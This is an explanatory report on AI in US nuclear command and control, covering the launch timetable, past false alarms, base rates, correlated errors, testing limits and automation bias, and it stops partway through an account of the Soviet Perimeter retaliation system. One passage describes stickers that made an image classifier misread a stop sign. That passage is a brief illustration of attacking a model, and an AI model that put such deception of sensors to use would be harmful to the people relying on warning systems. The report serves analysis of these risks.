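# AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and the US supply-chain rules for those systems

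## What nuclear command and continuity-of-government systems do, and where AI enters them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the collection of sensors, links, facilities, procedures and people that warns a government of nuclear attack, supports its decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and carries the order to the forces. Continuity of government consists of the plans, sites and communications that keep a lawful national authority working after an attack or disaster. In the United States, both serve the president. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024).

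The United States is now replacing much of this system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it comprises an estimated 250 separate ground, air and space systems, which are officially forecast to cost $154 billion to sustain and modernize from 2025 through 2034. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how the parts were added over decades without a single design, and dates the last significant upgrade to the 1980s.

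New equipment brings new software, some of which may include AI. That raises separate questions about whether a human still decides, whether the system is reliable, and whether the government can trust its suppliers and parts. Congress addressed suppliers in section 1659 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2018. A 2026 order to remove one AI supplier from US defense systems made supplier trust a practical problem for the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025.

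### One warning, step by step

The president has the least time to decide when responding to a Russian missile attack before the warheads land, an option called launch under attack. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), written by a former missile launch officer, gives a timetable for it.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of the rising missile |
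| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that the threat is real: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; warning teams confirm the attack and update the predicted targets |
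| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a choice and proves their identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon's war room formats and transmits the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads detonate in the United States |
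| 35 to 40 | US submarines begin to fire |

The satellite data go to several centers at once. The main ones are the North American Aerospace Defense Command, a joint US-Canadian warning organization in Colorado; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces and oversees NC3 as a whole; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams try to compare two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, because a fault or natural event that causes an error in one is unlikely to cause an error in the other. The official term for this method is dual phenomenology.

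The radars, the second source, have a range of about 3,000 miles, so they detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). By then, on Blair's timetable, the head of STRATCOM has already briefed the president. A president who did not wait for the radars could order a launch on satellite data alone.

The call begins as an emergency conference about what is happening. If the president wants to discuss strikes, it becomes a "nuclear decision conference", which has its own formal procedure. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president may ask for a strike that is not in the book. Knight-Boyle reports that STRATCOM can put together a small new strike fairly quickly, though lawyers still review it, and that there is no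 time in a crisis to design a large one.

The president then reads a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit". The code proves to the command center that the speaker is the president, but it doesn't unlock anything. The center turns the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Missile crews compare the authentication codes with codes from their own safes. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five two-person crews, and a crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys at the set time. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles even if the other three crews refuse, and nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

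Estimates of the president's decision time within the half hour vary widely. Blair allows about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports analysts' estimates of less than ten, and NTI, a nuclear-risk nonprofit, estimates two or three at best. The estimates differ because analysts set aside different amounts of time for confirming the attack and launching US missiles. Missiles from submarines close to the US coast might arrive in 15 minutes. The whole timetable would then have to be shorter, because in Blair's version the president is still deliberating at minute 17.

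The president can also wait. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea might well survive a first strike, so the United States could still retaliate hours later. Congress asked for a study of the time pressure on the president. In the resulting report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) advised keeping the option to respond promptly for its deterrent value while reducing the pressure to use it.

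### Always and never

Cortino and Murphy describe the standard for the whole system as "always/never". When the president orders a launch, the forces must always be able to carry it out, under any conditions. A weapon must never launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority.

The crew vote shows why these two demands conflict, since changing the number of votes required helps meet one but makes the other harder to meet. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack leaves each of the five crews with an even chance of being able to act. If two votes suffice, the squadron carries out a valid order about 81 percent of the time. If four were required, that would drop to 19 percent, but there would be better protection against misconduct or error because two crews acting wrongly could no longer launch anything. The unlock codes are a further barrier in either case.

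Warning involves the same trade-off. An alarm threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack also produces many false alarms, and raising it reduces those but makes late or missed warnings more likely. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so every alarm of one has been false, including those of 1979 and 1980.

Some changes reduce both errors. Chambers and colleagues cite warheads that are "one-point safe", meaning that a detonation at a single point in the explosive should not set off a nuclear yield. This design made accidents less likely and the weapons more useful to the military. An AI component could also reduce both errors if it distinguished attacks from harmless events better than the present equipment does. If it only moved the threshold for identifying an attack, or delivered the same judgment sooner, it would strengthen one side of the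 always/never requirement and weaken the other.

### What continuity of government adds

The timetable assumes a living president and a working Pentagon. Continuity-of-government planning is for the day when one or both are gone.

Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president becomes president if the president dies. The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 continues the line through the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet, starting with the secretary of state. Carrying out the succession is harder, because somebody has to find out which of these people is alive, reach that person, and give the forces a way to recognize the new president's order as genuine.

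If the Pentagon's command center fails, a backup site near Camp David in Maryland is formally next in line, followed by the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that can serve as a flying headquarters for the president and the secretary of defense. Blair thought STRATCOM's headquarters would take over in practice, because its staff are always on high alert and better prepared. Another aircraft, the E-6B, relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles if the underground control centers can't operate. Hardened satellites, radio links, land lines and undersea cables connect these posts, though Cortino and Murphy note that experts often question how much of the network would survive.

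These backups also matter before an attack lands, because a president who trusts that someone could still give a valid order afterward has less reason to launch immediately. For this reason, Chambers and colleagues put survivable forces and communications among their main recommendations. But redundancy weakens the "never" side, since every additional post that can pass on an order is another place for a mistake. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

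### Kinds of AI, and their places on the chain

Much of what people call AI in this setting is rule-based automation, in which a computer follows steps written by programmers, such as computing an impact point from a missile's track. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated in this sense, with human operators interpreting the results. Engineers can trace an error in such software line by line, but the software goes wrong when events occur that the programmers did not foresee.

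A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following such a list of steps. Training adjusts the model until it sorts the examples correctly, and its accuracy on new data depends on how closely those data resemble the examples. This is a problem for nuclear warning because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so developers must train on test launches, space launches, conventional missiles and simulations instead.

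Large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text, can summarize reports, draft options and, when given tools, take actions. They accept almost any input, so they are useful for untidy material such as intelligence reporting. But a wrong summary can read as smoothly as a right one, and a reader with seven minutes has little chance to check it against the original reports.

Classifiers are best suited to sensor processing, at the start of the chain. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches. Technical faults have caused several past false alarms, so software could also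 help with maintenance by detecting unusual patterns in a sensor's readings, which may mean the sensor is failing.

Data fusion, which comes next, uses software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture. This could be much faster, but it could also make the sources much less independent. If a single model processes both the infrared and the radar data, one flaw in that model can distort both, and comparing them no longer protects against the error.

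During the conference, AI could help planners adapt strike options or estimate how an adversary would respond, and it could summarize the situation for the president. Chambers and colleagues wanted better tools for presenting critical information but did not specify AI. They also listed information overload, groupthink and cognitive bias as separate causes of miscalculation, and faster summaries would not obviously fix any of these.

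AI has less to offer in message handling. A launch order is a short message in a strict format, and ordinary code can check it exactly, so a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time would be less reliable.

Every stage of the chain needs cyber defense. Older NC3 equipment was hard to hack because it had no connection to the internet, and Knight-Boyle expects the modernized system to be more exposed. Software that flags odd behavior on a network could help, and its errors would usually be less dangerous than errors in missile warning. Cortino and Murphy warn that attackers could also use AI to disrupt orders or sensor data from outside the system.

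### What is publicly known about current use

The public record contains little about AI in US nuclear command. In June 2026 the defense analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. The only continuing nuclear work they named was NC3 cybersecurity. The department was focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions, and had already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran, a conventional war.

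STRATCOM's commanders have spoken mostly about their intentions for AI. General Anthony Cotton said in October 2024 that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage" but stressed the need for a human decision in the loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. In 2025 he told the Senate that the command "will use" AI to speed up decisions, under human authority. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon was modernizing NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems. Salem's *STRATCOM* lists these efforts separately, so the remark does not establish that AI is going into NC3.

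Other projects are still in development or have only been announced. They include Northrop Grumman's track-sorting software and a plan by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. The Congressional Research Service points out that some warning radars serve both missile defense and nuclear warning. Software bought for the shield might therefore come to process data that nuclear warning also depends on.

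Based on the public record, the use of language models to advise a president during an attack or to draft launch messages is still speculation. The lack of public confirmation doesn't rule it out, because the government would have good reasons to keep such a system secret.

### The benefits that supporters claim

The best-supported claim is that AI could improve warning. Software that removes false tracks early and spots a broken sensor would spare officers some alarms and leave them more time for the rest. Agahi, who writes for an arms-control organization, agrees this is possible but adds that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, because that judgment requires political and military context the software may lack.

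STRATCOM's commanders emphasize speed as the benefit of AI. The value of that speed depends on whether the president gets the time saved. Faster assessment could give the president ten minutes to decide instead of seven, but it could also lead everyone to expect an answer sooner.

*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), first published in RealClear Defense in August 2026, makes the most ambitious case for using AI. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, rejects any AI authority over launch decisions or targets but wants AI to help forecast how an enemy would react. Peters imagines a model of Chinese decision-making built from leader profiles, assumed objectives and the current disposition of forces. For a conventional US strike on a naval base on Hainan island, the model might estimate a 68 percent chance of large conventional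 attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the result as one input among several. Peters argues that refusing to use such models is irresponsible if they predict better than people do.

The argument depends on that "if", and it is hard to see how anyone could establish it. A weather forecaster can check a 10 percent forecast against thousands of later days, but nuclear powers have never exchanged nuclear strikes, so there are no outcomes for checking the 10 percent for Guam. A planner might still give the number more weight than a colleague's hunch because it looks like a measurement. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a researcher who runs language models through hundreds of simulated crises makes a more modest claim: "The goal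 is not prediction. It is exploration." Used this way, a model can reveal a path to escalation that planners had missed, and they can judge whether it is plausible.

New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues, fairly, that AI decision support should be compared with the alternative, a handful of tired people on a conference call, rather than with perfection. Engineers can already make that comparison for sensor software by running old and new systems on the same recorded data and counting the false tracks. But they can test detection only on launches that were not nuclear attacks, and they have no recordings for testing advice to a president in a real nuclear crisis.

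## The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Three false alarms from the late Cold War provide much of the public evidence on how people respond when a warning system reports an attack that isn't happening. Two occurred at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), and declassified American records describe them in detail. The third occurred at a Soviet satellite control center, and the public account depends mainly on the memories of the officer on duty. In each case, a computer system gave a false report of an attack to officers who had minutes to respond. None of the incidents involved AI, but a faulty AI component could produce the same kind of false report.

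### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live display

In 1979 NORAD was testing new software on the computers that also processed live warnings. It had asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money, according to a briefing record in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). On November 9 a simulated Soviet attack from one of these tests reached the live display, and the system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern on the screens as an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles.

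Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by William Odom, military assistant to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But the warning satellites were working normally and detected no launches, and the radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on the display. Some of these sensors also sent data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles at the time. Officers at both places noticed the mismatch within a minute.

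The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, the middle of three levels of emergency call. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president. Brown told Carter that the officers on the call judged the warning false in less than six minutes, so nobody called the higher-level conference. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

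By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Brown said that no nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, wrote that bomber and missile forces "went on full alert". Brown gave his account sooner after the event and had better sources, but he also had reason to reassure the president.

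Press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. The Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation passed from the test software to the live display for reasons nobody fully explained. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

Brown told Carter that a new rule had made a recurrence impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days, for different reasons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on March 5 a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real, and that on March 6 an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Officers recognized both errors quickly, partly because they knew that tests were under way. NORAD eventually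 got its separate test center, at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO.

### June 1980: a failing chip

NORAD continuously sent the other command centers a filler message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In May 1980 a chip in the equipment that formatted these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the false alerts for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Brown sent Carter a chronology in *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980). The two accounts give the following sequence for the night of June 3.

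| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles from submarines, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed |
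| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers at every command center concluded within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater found that they did so because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the centers were receiving different numbers. NORAD's screen got its data by another route and never showed an attack. But NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else, so its officers could not see the error that had alarmed SAC.

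Several people stopped the escalation. SAC's commander had the engines shut down but kept the crews in their aircraft. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, and the Pentagon's duty officer ended the conference. The duty officer had earlier raised the call to a threat assessment conference, although the command centers already considered the data false. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way of closing the incident and ensuring everyone knew there was no attack. The threat assessment conference also set off standard precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had given the all-clear. A White House fact sheet forwarded by Brzezinski (1980) adds that the president's command aircraft taxied into position for takeoff.

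After that night, engineers installed a software check to catch the error. On June 6, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, the check did not stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the warning, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes. NORAD later changed the format of the filler message and added a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC's duty officers, who had been instructed to alert the bombers on any sign of attack, now had to first compare NORAD's warning with data direct from the sensors under most conditions.

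The investigators blamed the chip, which cost 46 cents. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests.

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, while GAO thought the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgments could be right, because an alert that never came near a launch order could still have alarmed Moscow. Brown considered the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real attack warning.

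In a well-known story, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 2,200 Soviet missiles, and Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when the all-clear came. The Archive's 2012 guide dates this to November 1979. Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980, although Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), a reprint of the same article, gives the November date. The hour fits the June alarm, which began at about 2:26 a.m., but the missile count matches no figure in Brown's chronology. The story may be broadly true, but it is weak evidence for how close either alarm came to reaching the president.

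### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

No comparable set of Soviet documents is public. The usual account comes from interviews Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov gave after the Cold War, especially to Hoffman (1999) for the Washington Post's *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* and to Aksenov (2013) for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*.

Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command center south of Moscow, shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983. A warning satellite signaled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. A red screen showed the word "launch", and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile's exhaust would stand out against dark space. That night, sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensors, and the software classified it as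 missile exhaust.

Operators who monitored the satellite's view told Petrov that they had seen no missiles, but protocol required him to go by the computer. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because any missiles would still be several minutes from their range. Petrov also distrusted the system, which was new, and did not believe that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction. No missiles arrived. Petrov told the BBC that he had never been certain and had put the odds at about even.

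Petrov had no authority to launch anything. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate would have needed confirmation from several systems. So the claim that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. By his account, he kept his superiors from receiving the alarm as a confirmed attack. That was valuable because relations with Washington were very bad, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner.

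### Would a trained model have done better?

A better missile classifier would not have prevented the alarms of June 1980, because the chip corrupted the messages after NORAD's computers had analyzed the sensor data correctly. The system needed a program to compare what went into the message equipment with what came out, and NORAD later added one using ordinary code.

The 1979 alarm would have been harder for a trained model to identify as false, because developers would have to train it partly on simulated attacks, and NORAD's display was showing one. A model with access only to that display might well have reported a real attack with high confidence. A model that also received the raw satellite and radar data could have noticed the contradiction, as the officers did, if it had been trained to give enough weight to sensors that detected nothing.

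The cloud reflection of 1983 was an unfamiliar input. A classifier chooses among the categories it has learned, so it can assign an input to one of them with high confidence even when the input belongs to none. Engineers with recordings of such reflections could train a model to reject them, and it might do so more consistently than a tired officer. But a model trained before anyone had recorded one would have had no example to learn from.

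Petrov resolved this problem by asking why anyone would attack with five missiles. Officers at NORAD and in Washington used similar reasoning. Odom's *Daily Report Item* on another false alarm says the likelihood of an attack was "very low from the beginning" because the radar reporting it was one of the last in the warning sequence. Engineers could write a rule like Odom's into software fairly easily. Petrov's reasoning would be more dangerous to automate, since an enemy who knew the system discounted small attacks could begin with one.

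Deliberate deception is a wider problem. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled the false data so well could have handled a real attack that came after a burst of false data. Trained models give an attacker more ways to deceive. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier classified it as a speed limit sign, though a person would still have seen a stop sign. Nobody has publicly shown an equivalent trick against missile-warning sensors, but a country planning an attack would have good reason to look for one and keep it secret.

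A confidence score does not solve this, because it may not measure what the president wants to know. On October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon reported a missile from a submarine, and Odom joined the conference call. His *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) describes NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The duty officer decided not to bring in Brown and Brzezinski because a second radar had not confirmed the report. A few weeks earlier, another radar had correctly reported an object with high confidence, but the object was space debris falling out of orbit. In both cases, the confidence applied to the equipment or the track and was little evidence of an attack.

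A trained model's confidence scores can also be unreliable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that image classifiers of the time tended to be overconfident, so that answers scored at 90 percent might be right much less often than that. Rescaling the scores against examples with known answers largely corrected this. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested such corrections and found that the scores became less reliable as the test data differed more from the training data. A first nuclear attack would probably differ from the training data in ways that nobody could measure in advance.

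### Why almost every alarm would be false

Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a system examines 10,000 ambiguous events a year, such as rocket launches, fires and falling debris. It wrongly classifies one harmless event in 10,000 as an attack and detects every real attack. Suppose also that one real attack is expected every 10,000 years.

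The system then gives one false alarm a year, or 10,000 in 10,000 years, and one true alarm in the same period. The chance that any given alarm is real is

real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms) = 1 / (1 + 10,000), or about 0.01 percent.

In this example, an alarm is about 99.99 percent likely to be false, but an officer who hears that the system is "99.99 percent accurate" might easily take that figure as the chance that the alarm is real.

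The attack rate is invented, and nobody knows the true one. The other numbers can be compared with real records. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,850 missile display conferences, the lowest level of call, between January 1979 and June 1980, or about 2,600 a year. Of those 3,850 conferences, 147 concerned possible threats to North America. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, roughly one for every thousand display conferences, and none was an attack. One of the four was a correct detection of a Soviet training launch of four missiles, one of which seemed at first to be heading for the United States.

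The chance that an alarm is real also depends on politics. If a crisis raised the expected rate of attack to one every ten years, the same alarm would have about a 9 percent chance of being real. Officers would be right to take it more seriously, even though the warning system was no more accurate. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous in a crisis, because people have the most reason to believe it then.

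### What a second sensor adds, and how it can fail

Now suppose that a second sensor checks every alarm and also mistakes one harmless event in 10,000 for an attack. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it will confirm only one of the 10,000 false alarms. Over 10,000 years the pair would produce one false alarm and one real one, so an alarm from both would have an even chance of being real, about 5,000 times the chance for an alarm from the first sensor alone.

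This gain disappears quickly if the sensors share a weakness. For example, they may use the same software, or models trained on the same data, so that some of the events that fool the first sensor always fool the second.

| Share of first-sensor false alarms that also fool the second through a common flaw | Joint false alarms in 10,000 years | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 percent |
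| 1 percent | About 101 | About 1 percent |
| 10 percent | About 1,001 | About 0.1 percent |
| All | 10,000 | About 0.01 percent |

If a flaw shared by both sensors causes just one in a hundred false alarms, requiring two sensors to agree loses nearly all its benefit. The false alarms that both sensors report are also more dangerous, because officers have learned to trust an alarm that two sensors confirm. In 1979 and 1980, the direct lines from the sensors protected against this because they bypassed the computer that was producing the false warnings.

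Using two different programs does not guarantee independence either. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program, a simplified decision rule for launching a missile interceptor. All the students used the same specification but worked separately. Across a million test cases, the programs rarely failed. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more often than would be expected if their errors were independent, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

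Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. Buying a second model from another company would provide some protection, but less than its error rate alone suggests.

Requiring two sensors to agree also makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If each sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks and their misses are independent, both will detect the same attack only about 98 percent of the time. The requirement strengthens the "never" side of the always/never standard but weakens the "always" side.

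### Three million trials without an error

How much testing would show that an AI component was reliable enough? Suppose that its true error rate is p and that each test is independent. The chance of n tests without an error is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To rule out an error rate of p with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which for small p gives n ≈ 3/p.

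Under what statisticians call the rule of three, testers need about three million independent trials without an error to show an error rate below one in a million. That would take 300 years at 10,000 real events a year, and more than 1,100 years at the rate of conferences in Hart and Goldwater's figures. If one error occurred in the test, they would need about 4.7 million trials.

Simulations can supply millions of trials in a day, but the calculation requires trials that resemble the conditions in which the system will work. Three million variations on a few hundred recorded launches contain much less information than three million separate launches. They also leave out whatever the simulation's designers did not think of, which in 1983 might have included the clouds. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever engineers retrain the model or change its software, because this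 makes it a different component. GAO told Congress in 1985 that NORAD's false events had continued despite the repairs.

Testing for missed attacks is harder still, because harmless events at least provide some real trials every day and nuclear attacks provide none.

Developers can partly avoid this problem. They can sometimes prove mathematically that a small program follows its specification, and they can restrict a model to a task where its errors do little harm. A modest claim also needs much less evidence. About 30,000 error-free trials would support an error rate below one in 10,000, but with the numbers used above, a system with that rate would still raise a false alarm every year.

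### Automation bias

If the machine can't be shown to be reliable enough, safety depends on how well a person judges its output. The officers of 1979 and 1980 judged it well, but experiments suggest that people often show automation bias, accepting a machine's answer when other evidence should raise doubt.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. All the students had instruments that were always accurate, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid wrongly told them to act, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

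Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a much larger study of a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, could then receive advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change the answer. The people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Whether participants switched their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

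These results suggest that some training in AI could make officers more trusting before it makes them more careful. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey. They had no experience of the equipment, no colleagues to consult and nothing at stake, so the study can't show how often a warning officer would defer to AI.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports later experiments that came closer to life-and-death decisions. Participants saw brief images of people marked as enemies or civilians and chose whether to fire on them from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants reversed their choice most of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

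Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 among the least experienced readers, and from 82 percent to 46 among the most experienced. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received ChatGPT's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They averaged 73 percent, against 85 percent for doctors who received advice without errors.

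In most of these experiments, participants had only their own judgment to check the machine against, but the officers of June 1980 could also see what the sensors were reporting. Brown told Carter that the same display boards showed both the computer's output and the sensor indications, and that the absence of any sensor indication made the duty officers suspect a false alarm from the start. An AI system that merged all the data into one assessment could remove the evidence officers need to reject that assessment. Showing the raw sensor readings beside the model's answer would preserve this evidence, although the students in the flight simulator often followed the aid even with correct instruments in view.

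### AI as a check on people and sensors

Supporters of AI in warning can reply that people and older machines caused all of these alarms. An operator set a switch wrong, engineers designed a filler message that looked like an attack, and SAC's duty officers started the bombers' engines on June 6, three days after the same fault had produced a false warning on the display. Software that continuously checked every warning against every sensor could have flagged the contradictions in seconds.

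There is good evidence from medicine that this can work. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 244 cancers, against 203 with the usual method, with a similar rate of false positives and 44 percent less reading work. The same kind of tool that misled radiologists in Dratsch's experiment improved screening when it was accurate and the clinic had organized the work around it.

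Cancer screening also gives developers the data to measure both missed cancers and false alarms, and to correct the system. It finds several cancers in every thousand women, and biopsies soon show whether a suspicious image was cancer. Nuclear warning has no real attacks to test against, so developers could measure only how well an AI check recognizes false alarms.

That might be enough for a limited role. Suppose that a model flags 90 percent of the false alarms in the base-rate example and no real ones. Officers would face a false alarm every ten years instead of every year, but an alarm that passed the check would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. Nobody can test the assumption that the model would never flag a real attack, so a model that could cancel an alarm by itself might suppress the only real one. If it could only point out a contradiction and show officers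 the sensor data behind it, a mistake would use up some of their few minutes, but they could still find the attack.

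## Automated retaliation, from the Soviet Perimeter system to current proposals

On the public evidence, the Soviet Union came closer than any other country to letting a machine order nuclear retaliation. Its system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, would have sent the launch order after an attack had killed the leaders or cut them off. Two American deterrence specialists have since proposed an AI system that could respond while the enemy's missiles were still in the air. Supporters of such systems argue that nobody would try a surprise attack if retaliation were automatic.

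### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners worried that jamming or a surprise attack would keep launch orders from reaching their missiles. Engineers therefore developed a command rocket, which carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcasts the launch order as it flies over the missile fields. Missilery.info's *Command Missile System (15P011) Perimeter System (15E601) with 15A11 missile* dates the decision to develop it to August 1974, the first flight to December 1979 and the start of duty to January 1985.

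An early and detailed account in English comes from Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. US officials confirmed key details. Blair described the following steps:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, sent a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the code that unlocked the missiles, and it allowed the station to act on its own.
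2. Equipment at the station monitored the link to the General Staff and checked for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the link failed and the sensors detected explosions, the equipment assembled a launch order and sent it through a buried antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. The command rockets launched automatically and broadcast the order during a 30-minute flight.
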